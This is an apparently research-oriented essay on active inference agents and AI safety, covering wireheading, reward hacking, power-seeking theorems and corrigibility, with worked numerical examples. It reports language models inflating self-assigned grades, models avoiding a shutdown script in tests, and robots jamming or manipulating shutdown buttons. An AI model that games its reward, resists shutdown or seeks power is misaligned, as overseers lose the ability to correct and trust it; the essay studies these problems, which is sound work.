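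Distributing an objective over thousands of units makes the stored values harder to edit, but the units still depend on the same sensors, so a steady picture in front of the camera could lower all their errors at once. Limiting the objective does not remove the incentive to wirehead either, since Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent can never receive more than 1 per step and still uses the box. Similarly, a homeostatic robot can warm its thermometer instead of the room. A robot has reason not to fake its readings if it foresees a bad result, such as running out of power after faking a full battery, and prefers to avoid that result. In that case, its model and its preferences over states protect it, as they did the plant robot.

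*Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that conflicting preferences might also help prevent wireheading. The post illustrates the problem with an active inference agent that wants to see paperclips and could connect its sensors to a paperclip simulator. It illustrates the safeguard with a student who wants to feel successful and plans to apply only to a university that is sure to admit her. She also wants her friend to think well of her, which pushes her to apply to a better one. The post includes no experiment, and a simulator that showed both success and an admiring friend would satisfy both preferences.

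### Evidence from reward-trained systems

Reward hacking, the exploitation of any gap between what designers measure and what they want, is common in current AI systems. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes it as persisting across generations of language models, including state-of-the-art ones, in forms such as flattering users and manipulating the length or format of answers. When developers fix one form, others tend to appear. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward hacking can also generalize to more serious misbehavior, such as hiding intentions, and survive later safety training.

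Wireheading is the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested it by letting language models grade their own work. They first considered an agent that can always tamper and always gets the maximum reward of 1 for it, while honest work yields at most r on average. They proved that each honest step then loses at least 1 − r on average, and that nothing the agent does later can make up the loss. This resembles Ring and Orseau's first statement with a box that is certain to exist.

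They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

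On summarization, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest one, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that did not depend on the incentive. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was about 0.20 with the incentive and near zero or negative without it. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks once it controlled its reward, but Mistral still reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

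The study shows that training can produce wireheading when the reward channel is open, and that closing the channel removes much of it. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they used small models and a very simple form of tampering. The models did not have to discover a weakness, because they were prompted for the number that determined their reward. Their behavior also doesn't show whether they were aiming at reward or had only learned to write high grades.

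No comparable test of active inference agents appears to have been published. The SMiRL agents that learned to end their episodes early come closest, but they had no prior preferences and did not alter their sensors. AXIOM could change what it observed only by playing its games.

Researchers could adapt Africa and Ting's design by giving an active inference agent an action that overrides one of its sensors. They could then vary how hard the agent's preferences are, whether those preferences apply to sensor readings or to states, and whether the agent has an information-gain term. These choices determine whether the plant robot tampers, but its designer also decides whether its model includes the glass. An experiment could show whether an agent that learns its own model learns to represent the override as tampering or mistakes it for a way to water the plant.

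## Instrumental convergence

An agent that doesn't tamper with its sensors has to pursue its goal in the world, which usually requires staying intact and having resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would therefore want many of the same things, including survival, resources, information and protection from having their goals changed. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) groups most of these aims as forms of power. The worry is that a capable agent would gain power in ways that harm people.

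### Counting reward functions

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and settle in one of them. It is rewarded only for where it ends up. If a reward function makes "off" the best of the four final states, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for any one of the rooms makes staying on the best choice. There are three rooms, so among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least three times as many favor staying on as favor switching off.

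Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general versions of this argument. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being there, because the agent has no control over it. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. One corollary is that, for most rearrangements of any reward function, agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time avoid ending up in any one particular state forever, as they usually would if shut down.

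But gaining power isn't always optimal. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the first is a detour. They caution that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, while trained agents are rarely optimal.

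Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of optimality. They require only that whenever an agent's settings lead it to choose the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to choose the larger set. Many decision rules meet this condition, including some that do not use reward, but a rule that always chooses "off" does not.

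Tarsney's version covers agents that maximize expected utility, for any utility function over final outcomes. Here, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. Enlarging the set never lowers the best expected utility, and if the set grows in every direction, every agent that cares about the outcomes strictly prefers the larger set. Survival preserves power in this sense, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left.

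But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, with even odds on the other two. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third gets an expected utility of 1 on the first path and 0.8 on the second, so it takes the first. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others gets 0.5 and 0.6, so it takes the second. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive under almost any utility function.

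### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the argument for catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

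The theorems of Turner and colleagues show a tendency to avoid shutdown and keep options open, but the step from there to accumulating resources at others' expense is a conjecture. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose a designer replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot example had ten dreams and three rooms, some dream would be the best final state for 10 out of 13 random reward functions. Either designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. In addition, an agent acts on the values it has, not on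 rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could not easily have ended up with the values of someone who robs her.

These objections are strong against treating the counts as forecasts, but they do not affect arguments about an agent whose reward is known. We can explain why the recycling robot goes to its charger without counting reward functions. Thorstad's case against severe misalignment is weaker because it relies partly on GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to infect everyone with tumors in order to cure cancer faster. A model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it would do as an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximize the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that penalizing visible power-seeking could teach a system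 to seek power discreetly.

### Survival, options and unpredictable people

The counting argument also applies to active inference agents, because their prior preferences, C, can be rearranged just like a reward function. If the robot knows where each plan leads, the divergence of the outcome from C is −ln C, so the robot goes wherever C is highest, which for most rearrangements means staying on. The argument also holds for soft preferences and uncertain outcomes, because relabelling the outcomes in both the forecast and C leaves the divergence unchanged. However, the argument requires that the relabelling not change the ambiguity of the observations. Thorstad's objections apply here as well, so it is more useful to ask what in these agents' objectives could lead them to seek power.

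Minimizing prediction error may give an agent a reason to preserve itself, because staying within expected states usually requires survival. Suppose a robot heats a room, and its preference distribution C gives a comfortable temperature a probability of 0.95. While the robot works, the room is comfortable 95% of the time and the divergence from C is zero. If it breaks down, the room is comfortable only 20% of the time and the divergence rises to 1.906. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid breaking down, just as a rewarded robot would. If an identical robot would take over, the divergence is zero either way and this reason disappears, unless C also covers the robot's own condition, as an organism's preferences cover its body temperature and blood sugar.

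Survival can also matter to an agent with no preferences. Kiefer discusses the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states. Such an agent explores for its own sake and seeks food so that it can keep exploring. If it expects to choose among four actions with equal probability at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, its future actions alone are worth ln 4/(1 − 0.9) = 13.9 nats, compared with zero if it dies.

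Another possible reason is the entropy in expected free energy, which breaks ties between plans and which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. But the usual measure of an agent's options is its empowerment, the most information that its actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

The maximum is over ways of choosing the action A, and S′ is the resulting state. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. The subtraction removes variety that the agent doesn't control, whereas expected free energy leaves it in. The table compares a screen that shows a coin toss with a lamp the robot can switch on or off. The first two columns of figures assume a fixed plan.

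| Device | Entropy of what the robot sees | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen showing a coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Lamp with a working switch | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Kiefer argues that maximizing empowerment and minimizing expected free energy are closely related, and cites a claim that empowerment is the special case in which all plans carry the same risk. In this example the two objectives favor different devices, because the information term in expected free energy concerns what observations reveal about hidden states, while empowerment concerns how actions affect observations. An agent that is curious about how its actions work will often gain control as a by-product, but it can also prefer a random shuttle to a car it can steer.

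The third possible reason is that other people are hard to predict. This gives a pure surprise minimizer a direct incentive to control them, as the agents that caught butterflies suggest. An agent with preferences has this incentive only if people's behavior moves outcomes away from C. Suppose C gives equal probability to a resident being at home or out, and the resident spends half the time at home. If the robot locked the door, the divergence would rise from 0 to 0.693, so it leaves the door unlocked. An agent rewarded with ln C would be indifferent between locking the door and leaving it unlocked. Soft preferences can therefore protect people's freedom, provided the designer includes that freedom in C. But if residents keep opening windows in a room the robot is supposed to keep warm, the robot has a reason to lock the windows.

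### Whether free energy minimization is the same thing

Some people discussing AI alignment online make the bolder claim that minimizing expected free energy is the same thing as instrumental convergence. They argue that an agent with no fixed horizon can always lower its expected free energy by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably, whatever its preferences.

This argument confuses a means that many agents share with the score that a single agent gives its plans. If the preference distribution C gives a probability of 0.99 to being switched off and 0.01 to being on, switching off scores 0.010 and staying on scores 4.605, so the agent minimizes expected free energy by switching itself off. Better planning helps agents with many different preferences, but it helps reward maximizers for the same reason. An agent that can already produce the distribution it prefers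 may gain nothing from better planning. The defensible claim is that minimizing expected free energy leads to power-seeking for many, but not all, choices of C.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines agency as a balance of curiosity and empowerment and assigns each classic instrumental goal to one or both. For example, it assigns resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both. Kapelko reports finding no instrumental goal that did not fit and describes this as an empirical result, but the only evidence is the table of assignments. The paper's formula also adds empowerment to a loss that the agent minimizes, so an agent that followed it would try to reduce its own control. Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency has weak formal grounds.

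### A universal agent and its empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to derive power-seeking from the objective of an ideal agent. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, which approaches the optimal policy π* as it learns. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term with weight λ that depends on the divergence KL[π*‖ζ], and interpret it as part of

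variational empowerment = I(actions; outcomes) − KL[π*‖ζ]

summed over the steps of a plan. They conclude that reducing the divergence maximizes empowerment, so a universal agent would seek power for its own sake and not only as a means to reward. None of the steps in this derivation holds up well.

The mutual information depends on how well someone could work out the agent's actions from the outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi equate the backward probability, that of the actions given the outcome, with π*, the forward probability that an optimal agent takes those actions. They also equate the agent's approximation of the backward probability with ζ. They justify both steps with two softmax formulas, which make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, a softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Under the paper's definition,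 however, π* takes the better action with certainty, so the two distributions differ even though they favor the same action. The backward and forward probabilities differ too. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp, an observer can tell from the lit lamp which button the agent pressed, however likely the agent was to press it. If the two probabilities were equal over a single step, an observer could learn nothing about the action from the outcome, and the mutual information would be zero.

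The link to free energy has a different fault. Hayashi and Takahashi define free energy as the divergence between the true joint distribution of actions and outcomes and the agent's model of it, then approximate this as prediction error plus a "regularization" term:

−E[ln (q(action | outcome) / p(action))]

Suppose the agent presses each button half the time and has a perfect model. The true divergence is zero. The approximation gives zero prediction error and −ln(1/0.5) = −0.693 for the second term, so the total is negative, which is impossible for a divergence. The difference of 0.693 is the mutual information between action and outcome. It appears because the formula uses the agent's belief about its action after seeing the outcome, whereas a valid factorization would use its belief before seeing the outcome. Millidge and colleagues found a similar substitution behind the information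 term in expected free energy.

In ordinary variational free energy, the corresponding term is a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, but in this formula it is a bonus. Hayashi and Takahashi say that they obtain empowerment by turning the regularization term "upside down", and appeal to "suitable rearrangements or sign conventions". Given their formula, changing the sign convention is harmless, because minimizing a quantity is the same as maximizing its negative. But writing the term as a bonus in the first place needs a justification.

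Even if we grant the formula, the conclusion doesn't follow. As the agent learns, KL[π*‖ζ] goes to zero, and variational empowerment then equals the mutual information, which need not be large. If the highest reward is in a room where no button works, an optimal agent goes there and has zero empowerment. Earlier in its learning, in a room with four working buttons and a divergence of 0.2, its variational empowerment could have been ln 4 − 0.2 = 1.19. Learning to act optimally can therefore lower empowerment.

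The rule for choosing actions also has a sign that changes. It selects the action with the highest value of

Q − λ ln(π*/ζ)

where Q is the action's estimated return. The main text makes λ positive, and the appendix makes it both positive and negative. Suppose the optimal policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture gives each 0.5. With λ = 1, the better action loses 0.59 and the worse one gains 1.61, so the term pushes the agent away from the policy it is supposed to approach. A negative λ fixes this rule, but the same λ appears in an overall objective that the agent minimizes, and there a negative value would reward divergence from the optimal policy. The rule also requires the agent to know π*, which is what it is trying to learn. Hayashi and Takahashi note that the original Self-AIXI corresponds to λ = 0, so the term that they interpret as empowerment is one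 that they added.

The paper reports no experiments. An engineer can give an agent a bonus for empowerment, and that agent would prefer a region where it has more control to one where it has less, even if the rewards were otherwise equal. That preference would come from the bonus, and the derivation doesn't show that AIXI, or an arbitrary active inference agent, has such a motive.

### A goal that can be met

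Tarsney's result about sets of lotteries that grow in every direction depends on expected utility. Because expected utility is linear in probabilities, an agent that maximizes it can nearly always gain by pushing those probabilities further. A distribution matcher gains nothing more once it can produce C exactly. Suppose the heating robot's C allows the temperature to be out of range with probability 0.001. The table compares the divergence from C with the expected reward of an agent whose reward is ln C.

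| Chance of being out of range | Divergence (lower is better) | Expected reward, ln C (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | −0.0701 |
| 0.001 | 0 | −0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | −0.0017 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | −0.0010 |

Both agents benefit from reducing the chance from 0.01 to 0.001. After that, the distribution matcher has no reason to add a second heater or lock the windows, while the reward maximizer still does. If the chance falls below 0.001, the matcher has a slight reason to loosen its control. The difference is modest in this example, since perfect control would gain the reward maximizer only another 0.0069. If adding a second heater carries a penalty larger than that in the same units, neither agent installs one.

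Even with no reason to take more control, the robot might do so if it has no reason not to. It could hold the chance at 0.001 with its ordinary heater or by taking over the building's power supply. If C covers only the temperature, both plans have a divergence of zero, and the robot's choice depends on how it breaks ties. A small penalty for energy use or side effects would break the tie in favor of the heater, but the designer has to include it.

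*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which maximizing virtually any fixed reward on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Incompetent agents are safe under these conditions. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over, while a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

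Giving a reward an upper limit is not enough to avoid the theorem, because a reward of 1 whenever the room is in range is also a fixed reward on outcomes. The theorem doesn't directly cover matching a soft C, which is not reward maximization. But C also has to represent what people want, and an agent that matches C has no reason to protect anything C leaves out.

### When the restraint fades

The distribution matcher's restraint depends on soft preferences. Doubling the strength of the preferences, by squaring the odds in C, lowers the allowed chance of being out of range from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. Reducing the actual chance from 0.001 to 0.0001 then lowers the divergence by 0.0055, whereas under the original preferences it raised the divergence by 0.0007. Tripling the original strength lowers the allowed chance to about 1 in a billion. Hard preferences therefore restore the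 incentive for ever tighter control.

Uncertainty also weakens the restraint, because an agent that is never sure it has done enough keeps having reasons to do more. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its heater leaves a 0.0001 or a 0.01 chance of the room going out of range. Its forecast is the average, 0.00505, and the divergence is 0.0041. It now has a reason to install a better thermometer or a spare heater, although its control may already be much better than C requires. If it assigns a 1% probability to a hidden fault that would certainly take the room out of range, its forecast cannot fall below 0.01 until it deals with that possibility.

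Over long horizons, the result depends on what kind of failure the robot expects. If C allows a chance of 0.001 at every step and the robot produces exactly that, the total divergence is zero however many steps there are, but the room will almost certainly leave the range at least once in 10,000 steps. A designer who wanted a chance of only 0.001 over the whole period would have to allow about 1 in 10 million per step, which makes the preferences much stricter.

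The risk of permanent failure accumulates over time. If the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of breaking down permanently, and the room then stays out of range, the probability that the room is out of range reaches 0.001 after 100 steps and 0.095 after 10,000. The divergence at step 10,000 alone is 0.344. A robot that plans only 100 steps ahead can accept this risk, but one that plans 10,000 steps ahead has a reason to protect itself.

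The restraint also applies only while the goal is within reach. If someone disconnects the heater and the room is certain to be out of range, the divergence is −ln 0.001 = 6.9, almost 500 times the figure in the first row of the table. A homeostatic agent can therefore be undemanding in normal conditions and still go to great lengths when something prevents it from meeting its goal. Soft, bounded preferences make an agent less likely to pursue unlimited power, but it still has a reason to seek enough power to meet its goal.

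### Several goals at once

A hungry animal doesn't usually spend its whole life collecting food, because it has other needs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips, as one example of a wider failure to balance several objectives. According to the paper, all animals have the basic ability to balance objectives, whereas engineers usually combine them by adding weighted terms to a single function.

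Matching a distribution encourages an agent, to some extent, to balance risk across variables. Suppose the robot also has to keep its battery in range, with the same allowance of 0.001, and the two variables are independent. It can accept a 0.005 chance of failure for each, or a 0.01 chance for one and none for the other. The total divergence is 0.0081 in the balanced case and 0.0151 in the unbalanced one, so the distribution matcher prefers the balanced case. An agent rewarded with ln C for each variable has a total expected reward of −0.071 in both cases. A designer could give a reward maximizer a similar preference by penalizing large errors in temperature or charge more than proportionally, but the distribution matcher's preference concerns the probabilities of failure rather than the size of the errors.

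Adding up the two divergences still lets the robot trade one need against the other. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that more usefulness should not make up for a failure of safety or truthfulness, and recommends against treating goals and active constraints as terms of the same kind in one weighted sum. Expected free energy is such a sum when C treats the variables as independent. If a plan lowers the divergence for the room by 0.5 and raises the divergence for the residents' safety by 0.4, the robot will choose it. To rule it out, the designer would have to either make the safety preference much harder, which brings back the incentive for ever tighter control, or check safety separately before the robot scores any plan.

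## Corrigibility

People may still have to stop a robot even if its designer carefully checked its plans in advance, because the check can fail. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect a corrigible agent to tolerate such intervention and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair a broken off switch or at least report it, and any agents it builds must accept correction too. The paper studies a small part of this, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes presses, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

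### The price of a button press

A reward maximizer that is shut down loses whatever reward it could still have earned. Rewarding it for shutting down can offset this loss, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose a robot's remaining work is worth 10, people will press its shutdown button with probability 0.2, and the robot receives c if it shuts down. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2c. If tampering reduces its reward by 1, jamming the button is worth 9 and tricking people into pressing it is worth c − 1. The robot therefore jams the button if c is below 5 and tricks people if c is above 11.25. If tampering doesn't reduce its reward, only c = 10 removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures, and warn that an agent rewarded too much for shutting down might deliberately do harm to alarm people into pressing the button.

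The correct payment also changes with the agent's prospects. A technique called utility indifference, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, therefore recalculates it after each action:

payment = expected value if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent receives this compensation on top of its shutdown score, so it expects the same total whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that it then shuts down on request and won't sacrifice any task value just to change the chance of a press.

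They also prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts as if nobody ever will. If it writes software for construction machines, it won't spend any time making them obey the button. It can also try to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5. It instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, which it values at 10 because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

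*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a test of whether current language models resist shutdown. Thirteen models solved a list of math problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a DeepMind team, explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad points out that the models had been told to finish a task and that no harm was at stake. An assigned task can therefore be enough to produce resistance, but the test is weak evidence about whether models would resist people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

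### Asking a person first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to give a robot an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to maximize the person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good for the person and −10 if it is bad.

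| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the person makes mistakes, a confident robot does better by acting without asking, and in this example it does so once it is more likely than the person to be right. This is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off, but the robot's confidence may be misplaced.

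The designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because that would make it much less useful. The proof also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what they want. If there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

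Even a rational person may know too little to judge whether an assistant should act. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Because neither has the other's information, the assistant's best policy is sometimes to act without waiting for approval.

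The game also assumes an agent that already tries to serve a person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is a difficult open problem, and instead offers a method for making any goal corrigible.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the objective. The agent adds up five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

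1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The gaps between the weights must be wide enough that gains on lower-weighted scores can't outweigh a loss on a higher-weighted one. For example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with a task score between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which loses the agent 14 points. The most it could gain from the scores for truth, caution and the task is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it asks for approval. Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal agent of this type waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Unlike the off-switch game, this result doesn't require the robot to be uncertain or the person to be rational. The proof is convincing, but mainly because the objective directly rewards the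 agent for waiting.

Nayebi motivates the design with a proof that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across a class of environments where shutdown yields no reward and tampering yields more than twice any genuine reward. But the proposed agent also maximizes a single number, the weighted sum of five scores, so its advantage comes from what the scores measure rather than how many there are.

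A further theorem covers many rounds, errors in the learned scores and agents that create other agents, but it guarantees very little about agents that plan ahead. It requires the safety margins to exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor γ. With the weights above, γ would have to be below about 0.024, and no weights that satisfy the theorem let it reach 0.1, so the agent must care less than a tenth as much about the next step as about the present one. The bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that, for such a small γ, exceeds a billion after ten steps.

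Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### What "off" means to an active inference agent

An active inference agent's behavior toward the button depends on how its prior preferences, C, treat being off. Suppose people press the button with probability 0.2 if the robot doesn't interfere, and C gives "off" a probability of 0.5. Whether the robot is off is plain to see, so there is no ambiguity, and the score is the divergence

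0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.193 nats

The robot can bring the divergence to zero by getting people to press the button half the time, for instance by annoying them slightly. If C assigns "off" a probability below 0.2, the robot benefits from making presses rarer. The table shows the divergence when the robot can only leave the button alone, jam it or press it.

| C for "off" | Leave it alone | Jam it | Press it | Choice |
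|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.051 | 2.996 | Jam |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.223 | 1.609 | Leave |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Leave |
| 0.90 | 1.363 | 2.303 | 0.105 | Press |

With these three options, the robot leaves the button alone if C assigns "off" a probability between about 0.08 and 0.65. If the robot can freely adjust the chance of a press, it leaves the button alone only when C's probability for "off" matches the chance that people would press the button without its influence.

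A reward maximizer whose utility is ln C, as in Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), is indifferent to the button when C assigns "off" a probability of 0.5, because both outcomes then have the same utility. At 0.2, where the distribution matcher would leave the button alone, the reward maximizer would jam it.

If C makes "off" improbable, the robot resists shutdown much as a reward maximizer does. If C instead makes "off" probable, the robot resembles the agents proposed in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own shutdown button if it could, so it would stop instead of escaping human control. If it can't reach the button, it may manipulate people into pressing it, although the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

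Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to show no tendency toward longer or shorter episodes. In a small grid world where pressing a button extends the episode from two steps to five, the agents randomize evenly between the two lengths, even if the longer one would let them collect far more coins. This removes a motive for staying on, but an even split isn't neutral, because the agents still press the button about half the time.

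Treating "off" as an ordinary expected state seems to work better, but only while the probability C gives it matches how often people press the button. Suppose C gives it 0.2, and then the robot develops a fault that makes people press with probability 0.6. The divergence rises to 0.382, while jamming the button still scores 0.223, so the robot jams the button just when people most need it. C therefore has to be updated as people's behavior changes, much as utility indifference has to be updated as the value of carrying on changes.

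The robot's other preferences can also give it a reason to interfere with the button. When the heating robot stops working, the temperature of its room diverges from C by 1.906. If the preferences about the button and the room are independent, a 0.2 chance of shutdown adds 0.2 × 1.906 = 0.381 to the total divergence. Jamming the button adds only 0.223, so the robot jams it even though C gives "off" a probability of exactly 0.2. The designer can prevent this by making a cold room likely under C whenever the robot is off. But if the heater then works poorly, being off fits C better than working does, and the robot has a slight reason to encourage button presses.

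The third possibility is to leave shutdown out of the robot's model. A robot that can't represent shutdown can't plan to prevent it, but it also has no reason to protect the button and might unplug it to free a socket for the heater. If the robot learns, it may still come to resist shutdown. It could notice that rooms get cold after people touch a certain switch, and start keeping people away from the switch. If it adds "off" to its model as a new state, C has to give that state some probability, and a small default value would make it dispreferred.

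### Correction as information

In the designs discussed so far, the robot learns nothing about its own conduct when a person presses the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot models the person's decision as a random event, it can never expect to do better by waiting for that decision than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. A more promising design treats people's wishes as a hidden state and sets C, the robot's prior preferences, to favor whatever they want. A press is then evidence that the robot has misjudged their wishes.

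Active inference seems well suited to corrigibility because it can value information directly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer to people: it may not value learning, and it may not be certain to learn their actual preferences. An information-gain term partly answers the first objection but does not address the second.

A reward for gaining information encourages a robot to learn rather than obey. A robot that can read the answer in someone's face gains the same information even if its off button is jammed. The reward also shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. For an action that might be good or bad, a reliable answer provides 0.673 nats of information when the robot is 60% confident, 0.056 when it is 99% confident and none when it is certain. Bayes' rule can't revise a probability of 1, so a robot that is certain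 and wrong will attribute every correction to human error. A designer could preserve some uncertainty by modeling people's wishes as changing over time, but too much uncertainty would leave the robot unable to act on what it has learned.

Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough even before this point. They imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate which drugs work best, and people's objections would not persuade it to stop, because the mistake is in how it interprets the evidence.

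Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that an urgent request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome should become more willing to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This is a good reply to arguments that consider only what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. But it assumes that the agent understands the request as a warning and has preferences about the harm, and in active inference both depend on the model and on C.

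### Changing the preferences themselves

Correction may also mean replacing C, the agent's preferences. Soares and colleagues note that an agent judges a proposed change by the goal it already has, and this applies equally to an active inference agent. Suppose residents want to reset the heating robot to keep the room cool. The robot would do well under the new preferences, but it has to score the change under its old ones, by which a cool room is a failure. It therefore has reason to resist.

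If an active inference agent believed that it was a free-energy minimizer, that belief would conflict with very few human demands, because what minimizes expected free energy depends on the agent's prior preferences, C, and knowing the theory doesn't change C. Some people in online discussions of AI alignment nevertheless doubt that such agents can be corrigible even in principle. They suggest that a sufficiently intelligent agent might read about the free energy principle, conclude that it is a free-energy minimizer, and disregard any human demand that conflicts with this belief.

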